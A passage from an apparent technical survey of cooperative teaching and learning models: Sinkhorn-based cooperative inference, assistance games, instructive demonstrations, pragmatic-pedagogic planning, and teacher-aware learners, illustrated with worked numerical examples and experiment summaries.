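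They also show that a small change to the starting table causes only a small change in the limit, though not necessarily in proportion. Suppose literal walkers stray onto forbidden grass 1 per cent of the time. In a two-by-two table, Sinkhorn scaling doesn't change the product of the two diagonal entries divided by the product of the other two, so we can calculate that the belief in "allowed" after pavement now settles at about 0.09 instead of 0. The Boltzmann model gives every action some probability, so a recursion that starts from it will never make the pavement complete proof that the grass is forbidden.

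Unequal priors can change the limit much more. If the learner starts with a probability of 2/3 that grass is allowed, its belief after pavement goes from 1/2 to 2/5 to 4/11 and so on, approaching 1/3. The limit is not zero because the equations treat the two demonstrations as equally frequent overall, while grass is allowed two times in three, so some of those cases have to use the pavement. Wang and colleagues' theory covers arbitrary priors with a version of the same scaling, but if the priors are unequal and the table contains zeros, the scaling may not converge.

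In the versions described so far, the teacher makes a single choice. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the method to data that arrive one at a time. In each round, the teacher and the learner rescale their shared table using the learner's current beliefs, the teacher picks an example from the rescaled table, and the learner updates on it. Both need to know what the learner believed at the start of the round.

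### From convergence to real people

These theorems describe a calculation, and they apply to two people only if both start from the same table. The equations have many solutions. With two demonstrations and two equally likely hypotheses, one solution is a reversed code in which walking on the grass means that it is forbidden, and in another the demonstrations convey nothing. Shafto and colleagues select a solution by specifying how the teacher would choose data, usually at random, before reasoning about the learner. Two people with different expectations about how an ordinary walker behaves could both reason correctly and still arrive at different conventions.

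Small differences in the starting table are less of a problem, unless the teacher is very selective. Wang and colleagues simulated pairs whose tables differed slightly, and found that the differences disrupted communication more as a parameter similar to α increased. At the extreme, each player relies completely on the pairing that looks best in their own table, and if those pairings differ, communication can fail altogether. This supports the argument for a moderate α. In their simulations, pairs who carried the scaling to its limit also coped better with altered tables than pairs who stopped after one step, but both members of a pair always reasoned to the same depth.

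Convergence is not evidence that real teachers and learners reason to the same depth, or that they go through these steps at all. Shafto and colleagues say that their model describes the outcome of the reasoning, which people might reach without any explicit recursion. A person might also stop reasoning at the first pedagogic teacher, or act as a literal walker only on some days. Milli and Dragan found that even a teacher model fitted to people's own demonstrations can mislead a pragmatic learner.

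## Why acting optimally is not always the best way to teach

Unlike the pedagogic teachers described so far, the teacher in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistance game cares only about the task, but still sometimes performs it suboptimally to inform the learner.

### Two players with one reward function

An assistance game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a reward parameter θ, which encodes what the teacher wants. Only the teacher sees θ, but the learner knows the probability of each value. At each step, both players see the current state s and choose actions, a for the teacher and b for the learner. They receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), see each other's actions, and move to a new state. The learner can base its choices on the states and actions it has seen, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ.

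Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model learning from demonstration as a game with two phases. In the learning phase, the teacher and the learner take turns. In the deployment phase, the learner acts alone, using what it has learned. The teacher's total reward is the reward from the first phase plus whatever the learner earns in the second. An expert demonstrator maximises only the first part, while a teacher who maximises the total will accept a lower reward during the demonstration if the learner's later gain is larger than that loss.

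In an assistance game, a change in belief is worth exactly the extra reward that the learner will earn as a result, so the game doesn't need a number like Ho and colleagues' κ. On the six-tile board, the teacher for whom both colours are safe loses 2 points by stepping onto purple and back. This lesson is worth nothing if the learner will only ever work on that board, but if the learner will work on the second board, where fear of purple would send it on a detour that loses 2 points, the lesson makes up for the teacher's loss after one run and produces a net gain from the second run on.

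### Planning for two players at once

Problems in which two cooperating players have different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen. The best general algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. Assistance games are easier because the players share all information except θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a planning problem for one agent. That agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees the state and both players' actions but not θ. At each step the coordinator tells the learner what to do and gives the teacher a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The teacher takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator sees that action and updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule. It therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP),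 a Markov decision process where the planner can't see part of the state. The hidden part is just θ, so the number of possible states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ.

The coordinator knows nothing about θ that the learner doesn't know, so the two have the same beliefs. These beliefs are a sufficient statistic, meaning they contain everything in the history of the game that matters for choosing well. The best pair of policies therefore needs to depend only on the current state and the learner's beliefs, though the teacher's policy also uses θ.

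A second theorem covers deployment, when the learner acts on its own and gets no further evidence about θ. The learner then does best by planning for the mean of θ under its beliefs, which extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about average reward functions. During the learning phase, the spread of its beliefs also matters, because its actions might lead the teacher to reveal more.

The last of the three theorems concerns best responses. A player's best response is the policy that earns the most reward given the other player's policy. If the teacher is an expert demonstrator, the learner's best response is to use IRL to form beliefs about θ and then act on the mean of those beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in some games, expert demonstration is not the teacher's best response to this learner.

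### Paperclips and staples

The proof uses a game with two moves. A teacher wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The teacher goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The learner then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

An expert makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. The expert might make one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2, where all three choices are equally good. A learner that assumes it is watching an expert and sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the learner makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, because at θ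 = 1/2 these are worth 50 and 90 of either kind are worth only 45.

| Teacher makes | Learner makes | Total for both moves | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

A teacher who knows how the learner will respond should compare the totals. Two staples and one of each are equally good when

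92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

Similarly, 92θ = 51 gives θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The best teacher makes one of each whenever θ lies between these two values. At θ = 0.49, this teacher gives up 0.02 on the first move, because two staples would have been worth 1.02 instead of 1. The learner then produces items worth 50 instead of 45.9, so the teacher gains about 4.1 overall.

The demonstration that earns more at θ = 0.49 also leaves the learner with a false belief. Having seen one of each, the learner concludes that θ is exactly 1/2. Two staples would have led it to the true conclusion that θ is below 1/2, followed by a worse decision. The teacher in an assistance game is interested in what the learner will do, and a slightly wrong belief can be good enough for that. (A learner that expected this teacher would conclude only that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and would still make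 50 of each.)

If the learner knew θ, it would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, a slightly wider range than the teacher's. At θ = 0.445, for example, getting the learner to make 50 of each adds 0.05 to the value of the learner's output but reduces the value of the teacher's own output by 0.11, so the teacher makes two staples.

The theorem establishes only that games like this exist. Even here, the expert's choice is best for about 89 per cent of the values of θ, and teaching raises the average total over all values from 69 to about 69.3. The gain comes mostly from values where the expert's best options are nearly tied, so the teacher loses little by switching but the switch makes a large difference to the learner.

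### Choosing an instructive path

With three actions each, we can compare every option by hand. For longer tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an approximation for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A learner that matches feature counts looks for weights under which the teacher's expected counts would equal the counts it observed. To convey the weights θ, the teacher should therefore produce the counts that this learner would expect from someone with those weights. The rule is to choose the path ξ that maximises

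θ · φ(ξ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(ξ)‖².

Here φ(ξ) is the path's feature counts, φ_θ is the target counts, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between them, which is the sum of the squared differences across features. The first term is the reward from the path. The number η (eta) sets how much reward the teacher will give up to get closer to the target.

Suppose a teacher has ten steps to divide between place A, where each step is worth 3, and place B, where each is worth 2. An expert spends all ten at A. But suppose the learner expects a noisy teacher whose steps follow the Boltzmann model with a temperature of 2.5. With these rewards, such a teacher would spend six steps at A and four at B on average, so those are the target counts. A path with n steps at A earns 20 + n, and its squared distance from the target is 2(n − 6)². If η is 0.25, the best choice is seven steps at A and three at B, which earns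 3 less than the expert's path.

The learner would conclude from the expert's path that A is better than B by as much as its assumptions allow. It would infer a difference of 2.1 per step from the seven-three split, and 1.0, the correct value, from a six-four split. One path from the instructive teacher shows the learner roughly what it would otherwise have to find by averaging over many noisy paths.

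The squared distance stands in for regret, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the correct measure but which takes a lot of computation. The substitution can go wrong because the distance gives every feature the same importance. On the six-tile board, a teacher using it would never cross purple. If the learner applies maximum entropy to the seven paths considered earlier, a teacher for whom both colours are safe has target counts of about 2.9 moves, 1.1 orange tiles and 0.3 purple tiles. The short path is closest to this target, mostly because of its number of moves, with a squared distance of 0.9 compared to at least 1.3 for the others. It also earns the most, so the rule selects it whatever η is.

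### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated navigation task on a grid. Each feature was strongest at one point, which both players knew, and faded with distance from it. The feature weights were random numbers between −1 and 1, so some places were attractive and others were to be avoided. The teacher steered a robot from the middle of the map for the first half of the time, and then the learner took over from a random position. Every demonstration lasted equally long, so differences in length couldn't dominate the distance as they do on the six-tile board.

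The learner used maximum-entropy IRL. The experiment compared expert and instructive demonstrations on the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights in each condition, with either 3 or 10 features. In an example with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the learner found out little beyond where the maximum was. The instructive teacher visited both areas, and the learner's estimate of the reward function was much closer to the truth.

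Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the learner's regret, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the distributions of paths that the two reward functions would produce. The measures were only loosely related, so each result adds some evidence beyond the others. The advantage on the last two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, perhaps because a single path can't show 10 features well.

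The F statistic, which compares the variation due to the type of demonstration with the unexplained variation, was above 962 for every measure. The advantage was therefore very consistent, though F doesn't measure its size. The conditions also favoured teaching, because the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the learner used and the experimenters had tuned η beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour, as people did in Ho and colleagues' experiments.

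### Why the learner should expect some mistakes

In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the learner expected the teacher to be. Regret from instructive demonstrations was lowest when the learner expected a moderate amount of noise. The example with two places shows why. The table shows how many of the ten steps the learner would expect a teacher to spend at A, which is worth 3 per step, for two possible values of B.

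| Temperature the learner assumes | If B is worth 2 | If B is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (almost no mistakes) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2.5 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 100 (almost random) | 5.0 | 5.1 |

A learner that expects almost no mistakes predicts the same behaviour in both cases, so the teacher has no target to distinguish them. The same problem arises with a learner that expects almost random behaviour, because it assumes that the teacher's actions depend little on the reward. With a temperature of 2.5, the two targets are far enough apart for the teacher to aim at one of them.

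This is a reason to assume noise even when the teacher is careful. The Boltzmann model was meant to allow for errors, but here it also lets a deliberate teacher choose from a range of distinguishable demonstrations.

### Who agrees on the plan?

The optimal pair of policies is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the teacher saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow their half of such a plan, though they suggest the plan might help train people to teach. They leave open how two independent players would arrive at policies that suit each other.

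The paperclips and staples game shows the difficulty because it has a second solution, with a reversed code in which the learner responds to two paperclips by making staples and to two staples by making paperclips. A teacher who wants only staples then makes two worthless paperclips and receives 90 staples. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, and the average total is only about 1 point lower than with the ordinary code. But if this teacher uses the ordinary code while the learner uses the reversed one, the teacher makes two staples, gets 90 paperclips and scores 2 instead of 92.

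The objection is weaker against instructive demonstrations than against the optimal pair. An instructive teacher only needs to know that the learner treats people as experts, which rules out the reversed code, and the learner doesn't need to know it is being taught. But the teacher still has to predict the learner's inferences, and a person who has never seen the algorithm may predict them badly.

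Two players might also find a workable pair of policies through experience. A post on the forum LessWrong, *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, proves that a learner can choose its policy so that both players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing alone. The proof assumes that the learner is teachable within the time available, an assumption described in the post as "somewhat cheating" because it packs several steps into one. The reversed code is also a Nash equilibrium, so convergence alone doesn't guarantee the best result.

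Computation is a separate obstacle, because the coordinator's rule for the teacher must list an action for every possible θ. With three actions and 20 possible values of θ, there are already 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different rules at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) point out this exponential growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and develop a more efficient method that uses the fact that the teacher has full information.

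### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extended the computation to a much larger problem. Its learner helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft but can't see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain 1 point each time a block is correctly placed or removed, and lose 1 point each time it is done incorrectly.

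The training method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the other player will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to compare possible moves. In a first test with a simulated builder, the learner trained this way completed 27 per cent of the house. The best learner trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, which has to learn prediction and action together, completed 7 per cent.

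Laidlaw and colleagues also had to decide how the simulated builder should behave. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them with an experienced player as assistant. Simulated builders trained only to maximise reward predicted these people's moves badly, with log losses of 12.23 and 6.85 when people built alone, compared to 1.89 for the best imitation of the recordings. They also made the worst training partners, while the best combined imitation with planning. With such a partner, the final learner cut the builder's placements and removals from 245 to 179.

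In one study, 16 participants needed significantly fewer actions with this learner than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for a learner trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human.

However, the simulated builder doesn't teach in the sense of the 2016 theory. It stays fixed while the learner trains, so training produces a best response to one human policy, not an optimal pair of policies. In the formal model, the human policy depends on the state of the building and the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but in the earlier result the policy also depends on the learner's beliefs. A teacher needs to take those beliefs into account because repeating a lesson the learner has already understood is pointless. The models used in practice take the history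 of play as input, so they could reproduce any teaching in the recorded sessions, but they aren't trained to improve on it.

The real participants may have taught a little. When the learner built walls too high and a participant removed one of the extra blocks, the learner worked out the correct height and removed the rest, which impressed participants. But removing a wrong block also earns a point, so a builder who had forgotten about the learner would do the same. To find out whether participants were teaching, an experimenter would have to check whether they removed different blocks, or removed them sooner, when they thought the learner would generalise.

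### Learning a code together

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies coordination between a teacher and a learner in a game of T rounds. In each round, the teacher sees the current preference and acts, the learner sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward that the learner can observe. The preference may change from round to round, but not in reaction to what the players do, so the model doesn't cover a film service whose recommendations change its users' tastes.

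They measure success by assistance regret, which differs from regret as defined earlier. It is

(1 − 1/e) × (total for the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total earned),

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. They give one algorithm for the teacher and one for the learner under which this quantity grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best pair would have earned.

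The teacher's algorithm computes a plan for both players from the preferences seen so far, and the teacher carries out the human half. The learner doesn't see the plan, but it learns from the rewards which response works best for each action the teacher might take, so it gradually picks up what the teacher's actions mean. The plan has to change rarely enough for the learner to keep up.

If the players can agree on a code in advance, the growth falls to √T. Whenever the plan changes, the teacher interrupts normal play with a prearranged random sequence of actions, then encodes the learner's new policy in its next actions. If each player has three possible actions and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the sequence takes 17 rounds and the policy another three. The teacher ignores the reward during those 20 rounds.

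No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction better than 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The limit comes from the case where the teacher's actions serve only as signals. With k signals, the learner can have at most k different responses, and each response satisfies some of the possible preferences. Choosing the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences is a well-known hard problem with this same limit. The limit applies even when one planner controls both players.

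This teacher does teach, because it chooses its actions partly to influence what the learner does. It is an open-loop teacher, since it follows its plan without checking whether the learner has caught up. But the guarantee holds only if the teacher runs the prescribed algorithm, which requires solving a large optimisation problem as preferences accumulate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the teacher and learner have agreed on how to learn policies, instead of on the policies themselves, but a human user has made neither agreement. Their learner also sees its reward in every round, whereas one that learns only from demonstrations has to infer the teacher's preferences from the teacher's behaviour.

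## A learner who knows it is being taught

The instructive teacher in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments teaches a learner that assumes every demonstration is ordinary expert behaviour. A pragmatic learner knows that the teacher chose the demonstration to inform it, so it can infer more from the same action and learn from what the teacher didn't do, as in the example of the grass and the pavement.

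### Soup or a sandwich

Malik and colleagues study a game in which a teacher and a learner cook together. On each turn, each player adds one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. A sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, while soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Both players receive a reward of 1 if they make the meal the teacher wants and 0 otherwise. At the start, the learner assigns a probability of 1/2 to each meal.

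Suppose the teacher acts as if cooking alone. Any of the three ingredients is a good start for soup, so a teacher who wants soup picks each a third of the time. Only bread and meat are good starts for a sandwich, so a teacher who wants one picks each half the time. A literal learner who sees bread gives "sandwich" a probability of

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

Meat leads to the same belief, and only tomatoes settle the question. In games with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, pairs like this failed to make the right meal up to half the time.

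In the best joint solution, a teacher who wants soup starts with tomatoes and one who wants a sandwich waits. A teacher cooking alone would have no reason to wait, because it doesn't help make either meal. The pragmatic learner knows that a teacher who wanted soup would have added tomatoes, so it infers that this one wants a sandwich, and the pair makes the right meal every time. Malik and colleagues explain that adding an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the learner than waiting, but if soup always began with tomatoes, adding bread would seem to identify the sandwich equally well.

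### Solving for both players at once

To compute such a solution, we need a teacher who anticipates the learner's interpretation and a learner who anticipates that teacher. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, do this for a teacher who makes Boltzmann errors. Let b be the learner's belief about the reward parameter θ, u the learner's action and a the teacher's. The teacher sees u before choosing a, because people can usually tell what a robot is about to do from how it starts to move. The solution has to satisfy three equations:

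P(a | s, b, u; θ) ∝ exp(Q(s, b, a, u; θ)/T)

b⁺(θ) ∝ P(a | s, b, u; θ) b(θ)

Q(s, b, a, u; θ) = R(s, a, u; θ) + γ E[Q(s′, b⁺, a′, u′; θ)]

The first equation is the Boltzmann model, and the second is Bayes' rule with the teacher's true probabilities as the likelihood. The third is the pragmatic-pedagogic Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The learner's next action u′ is the best one given b⁺, and a′ is the teacher's noisy choice after seeing u′.

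The equations are circular because an action's value depends on what the learner will conclude from it, which depends on how likely teachers with different goals are to take it, which in turn depends on its value. A solution is a fixed point, where the teacher's choices and the learner's interpretation are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game and find such a point at every step.

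The method was tested in a simulated kitchen where only the learner can purée tomatoes or toast bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. In one example, the teacher wants soup but the learner initially thinks the goal is salad. When the teacher waits on the second turn, the pragmatic learner infers soup, because a teacher who wanted salad would have added spinach. A literal learner, which assumes the teacher acts as if the learner already knew the recipe, sees the same actions but fails to infer the goal.

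With four recipes, all equally likely at the start, the pairs made the right meal this often:

| Teacher's temperature | Teacher ignores the learner's inferences, literal learner | Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| no errors | 71% | 100% |

The pragmatic pair has little advantage at temperature 1 because the reward is at most 1. The teacher is then only about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action that guarantees the right meal as one that ruins it, so its choices carry little information however the learner interprets them.

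The two columns differ in both the teacher and the learner, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Malik and colleagues varied teacher and learner separately in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. Averaged over learners trained to expect different kinds of teacher, pairs with a pedagogic teacher succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, even when that teacher made Boltzmann errors. Pairs with a teacher who acted as if alone succeeded about 70 per cent of the time when the teacher made no errors and about 40 per cent when it made Boltzmann errors. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the teacher. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with people, which they call very preliminary, and found some evidence that people teach when they work with a robot.

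### A faster way to plan

Malik and colleagues' main contribution is a way to find the joint solution with less computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' imaginary coordinator considers rules for the teacher, but most of them are unnecessary because the teacher knows θ and can work out the best action without help.

The new method considers only plans for the learner. A plan σ consists of an action to take now and, for each action a that the teacher might take, a further plan σ(a). Once we fix the plan, we know how the learner will react to everything the teacher could do, so we can let the teacher pick whatever is best:

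V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max_a E[V_σ(a)(s′, θ)].

Malik and colleagues prove that this method, called the modified Bellman update, still finds an optimal pair of policies. With two ingredients, each player has three possible actions, including doing nothing. With six recipes, the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options at each step, and the modified update reduces this to 3.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
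|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update is about 3,500 times faster. When a third ingredient was added, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The same idea speeds up approximate planning methods, and Malik and colleagues used one of these to solve a game with about 10¹⁰ states.

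The update also allows for imperfect teachers. The learner averages over the teacher's actions, weighting each by how likely the teacher is to take it, instead of taking the maximum. These probabilities can come from any model that makes them depend on the values of the actions, such as the Boltzmann model.

The learner still has to plan over its own possible beliefs. Fisac and colleagues point out that problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete, which means no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

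### The ceiling on a literal learner's belief

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games where most of this planning is unnecessary. They start with a limit on what a literal learner can infer. Suppose the learner assigns probability b to the teacher's true goal and b′ to a single rival goal. In the current state, k actions are optimal under the true goal, and all of them are among the m actions that are optimal under the rival.

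A faultless expert working alone has no preference among equally good actions. The expert takes any one of them with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. After seeing an action that is optimal under both, the literal learner's belief in the true goal is

(b/k) / (b/k + b′/m) = m b / (m b + k b′).

This is always below 1 if the learner initially gave the rival any probability. The formula already assumes a faultless expert, so expecting more care from the teacher can't raise the belief further. If k and m are equal, the learner's belief doesn't change. In the cooking example, k is 2 for the sandwich and m is 3 for the soup, which gives the 0.6 we calculated above. With more than two goals, the learner drops those for which the observed action isn't optimal, divides each remaining goal's prior probability by its number of optimal actions, and rescales the results to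 add up to 1.

Lazarski and Fisac's example is a building task with four blocks. The teacher and learner have already stacked two, and each will place one more, starting with the teacher. The teacher wants either a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

| Teacher's block | Learner's block | Total if the goal is low | Total if the goal is tall |
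|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

For the low shape, the only good move is the side, so k is 1. For the tall shape, an expert working alone could place the two blocks in either order, so m is 2. If the learner starts with a probability of b for the low shape, its belief after seeing a side block is

2b / (2b + (1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

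The learner builds whichever shape it considers more likely, so it continues with the low shape only if its belief in that shape is above 1/2. The formula gives exactly 1/2 when b is 1/3. When b is below 1/3, the teacher can't get the low shape. If the teacher puts a block at the side, the learner still expects the tall shape and puts its own on top. If the teacher puts a block on top, the learner puts its own at the side, so they build the tall shape either way. Lazarski and Fisac call this learner incorrigible over the short term, because the teacher can't redirect it.

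### How the side block becomes conclusive

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fisac use a chain of four players, each of whom reasons about the one before:

- The solitary expert works towards the goal and ignores the learner.
- The literal learner assumes it is watching the solitary expert.
- The pedagogic teacher predicts how the literal learner will respond and chooses the action with the best expected outcome.
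- The pragmatic learner assumes it is watching the pedagogic teacher.

The literal learner in this chain makes Boltzmann errors when it responds. Let b be 0.1 and its temperature be 1. After a side block, it believes in the low shape with probability 0.18 and puts its own block at the side with probability 0.22. After a top block, it is certain of the tall shape and puts its own block on top, by mistake, with probability 0.12. We can use these probabilities and the payoffs above to calculate the pedagogic teacher's expected payoff.

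| Goal | Teacher puts a block at the side | Teacher puts a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.56 | 1.76 |

A teacher who wants the low shape prefers to place a block at the side. The solitary expert considered the top and side equally good for the tall shape, but a teacher who wants that shape prefers the top because a block there makes the literal learner certain of the goal. A faultless pedagogic teacher will therefore never use a side block for the tall shape. A pragmatic learner that sees a side block becomes certain that the goal is the low shape, unless it had completely ruled that shape out, and puts its own block at the side too.

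This certainty depends on assuming that the teacher responds to small differences. For the tall shape, the two options differ by only 0.2. If the pragmatic learner expects a teacher with a temperature of 1, a side block raises its belief in the low shape only from 0.10 to 0.14. Its belief exceeds 1/2 when it assumes a temperature below about 0.1.

The pedagogic teacher's choice also depends on the literal learner making errors. If the learner always chose the better response, it would build the tall shape after either action, and the teacher would have no reason to prefer one action over the other. When the literal learner's temperature is 0.1, the teacher gains about six millionths of a point by using the top block for the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac show that the pragmatic learner still reaches certainty as both temperatures go to zero, if the teacher's falls fast enough compared with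 the literal learner's. The result holds mathematically, but a person is unlikely to act on an advantage of six millionths of a point.

### When teaching is free

In the block game, the teacher can signal any of the shapes and the pair can still earn a total of 2, the most they could earn if the learner had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fisac call this zero-cost pedagogy. It requires that, for every goal, the pair earns as much as a fully informed pair would when the pedagogic teacher takes any of its best actions and the learner gives its best response.

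Lazarski and Fisac's theorem has two conditions, which must hold at the current state and belief. No action can be best for the pedagogic teacher under more than one goal, and pedagogy must have zero cost. If both hold, the pedagogic teacher and the pragmatic learner form an optimal pair for the rest of the game, in the limit where neither makes errors. This is because the teacher's first action identifies the goal, after which the two can play as a fully informed pair. No pair could do better under any goal, so neither player can gain by changing policy.

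Lazarski and Fisac also give an algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, that checks the conditions and, if they hold, lists which actions signal which goal. It avoids planning over beliefs, and its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. They validate it by computing the learners' beliefs in the block example for different priors and temperatures, without human participants.

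The conditions exclude many games. If there are more goals than actions the teacher can take, some goals must share an action, and the learner can't tell them apart in one step. The block game would have this problem if it had a third possible shape, because the teacher has only two options. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work the cases where an action still fits several goals after pedagogic reasoning.

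A teacher may also have to give up some reward to send a signal, as on the six-tile board and in the paperclips and staples game. The signal can still be worth sending, but the theorem no longer guarantees that one round of reasoning finds the best pair of policies.

Finally, the players need to start from the same model, because a reversed code may work as well as the obvious one. In Fisac and colleagues' example, a teacher presses a blue or red button to request a blue or red object. Matching the colors and swapping them yield the same payoffs, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer either code. Lazarski and Fisac rely on the solitary expert as a shared starting point that makes one code stand out. The block game hardly needs such a starting point, because only a side block can lead to a full score for the low shape, which leaves the top block for the tall one.

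### Robot arms that check their own demonstrations

The methods so far need a list of goals and a way to calculate the value of every action. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, instead trained two simulated robot arms, a teacher and a learner, to arrange three coloured blocks. Each of the 35 possible goals specified which blocks should be close together or on top of one another. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together and the teacher wants the blue block near the green one. Moving blue over to green might suggest that blue should be near red, but moving green over to blue avoids this.

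The teacher trained first, by reinforcement learning. A pedagogic teacher received an extra reward whenever it both reached its goal and could infer that goal from its own movements, using Bayes' rule and its own policy. In 500 situations where one demonstration could satisfy two goals, this teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 9 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a teacher trained only to reach its goals.

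The learner then watched demonstrations and guessed the goal of each, and the teacher told it whether the guess was right. It also practised on its own. A pragmatic learner received an extra reward when it could infer its goals from its own movements. The table gives the percentage of goals the learner inferred correctly, followed by the percentage it could reach.

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 per goal | 1,000 per goal |
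|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 31 / 50 | 69 / 91 | 75 / 93 |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 61 / 85 | 76 / 96 | 76 / 97 |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 50 / 63 | 79 / 92 | 80 / 95 |
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | 69 / 89 | 82 / 97 | 85 / 97 |

The advantage was largest when demonstrations were scarce. With 100 demonstrations per goal, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher, even with an ordinary teacher. This suggests that much of the improvement didn't come from recognising that someone was teaching. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither robot had a model of the other's policy. Each used its own instead, which may work well for two similar robots but is riskier when a person teaches a machine.

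### Learning from the examples a teacher passes over

Many machine-learning systems don't keep a probability for each hypothesis at all. They have one set of parameters w, which they adjust slightly after each example in the direction that would reduce their error. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, show how such a learner can take account of a teacher's choices. At each step, the teacher sees a random batch of 20 examples and picks the one that should bring an ordinary learner closest to the right parameters. The ordinary learner changes w by −ηg, where g is the gradient of its error on the chosen example and η is the step size. The teacher-aware learner changes w by

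−ηg − 2βη²(g − ḡ).

Here ḡ is the average gradient over the batch, weighted by the learner's estimate of how likely the teacher was to choose each example. β is how selective the learner thinks the teacher is. The extra term moves the learner further in the direction that sets the chosen example apart from the others. If β is 0, the learner assumes the teacher picks at random, and the extra term disappears.

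Yuan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough β, the teacher-aware learner makes at least as much progress in a step as the ordinary one. The main conditions are that the learner also estimates the chosen example to be the most helpful, and that the example's advantage over the runner-up points towards the right parameters.

One test used inverse reinforcement learning on an 8 × 8 grid with a random reward on each tile. Each example was a tile and the direction to move from it. The teacher-aware learner clearly outperformed the ordinary one, as it did in tests on regression and image classification. It did so even when it saw only one of the examples the teacher had passed over. It also learned steadily from a hostile teacher who always picked the least helpful example, provided it knew this and made β negative. The ordinary learner barely improved with that teacher, so knowing how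 someone selects examples can help even when the examples are poor.

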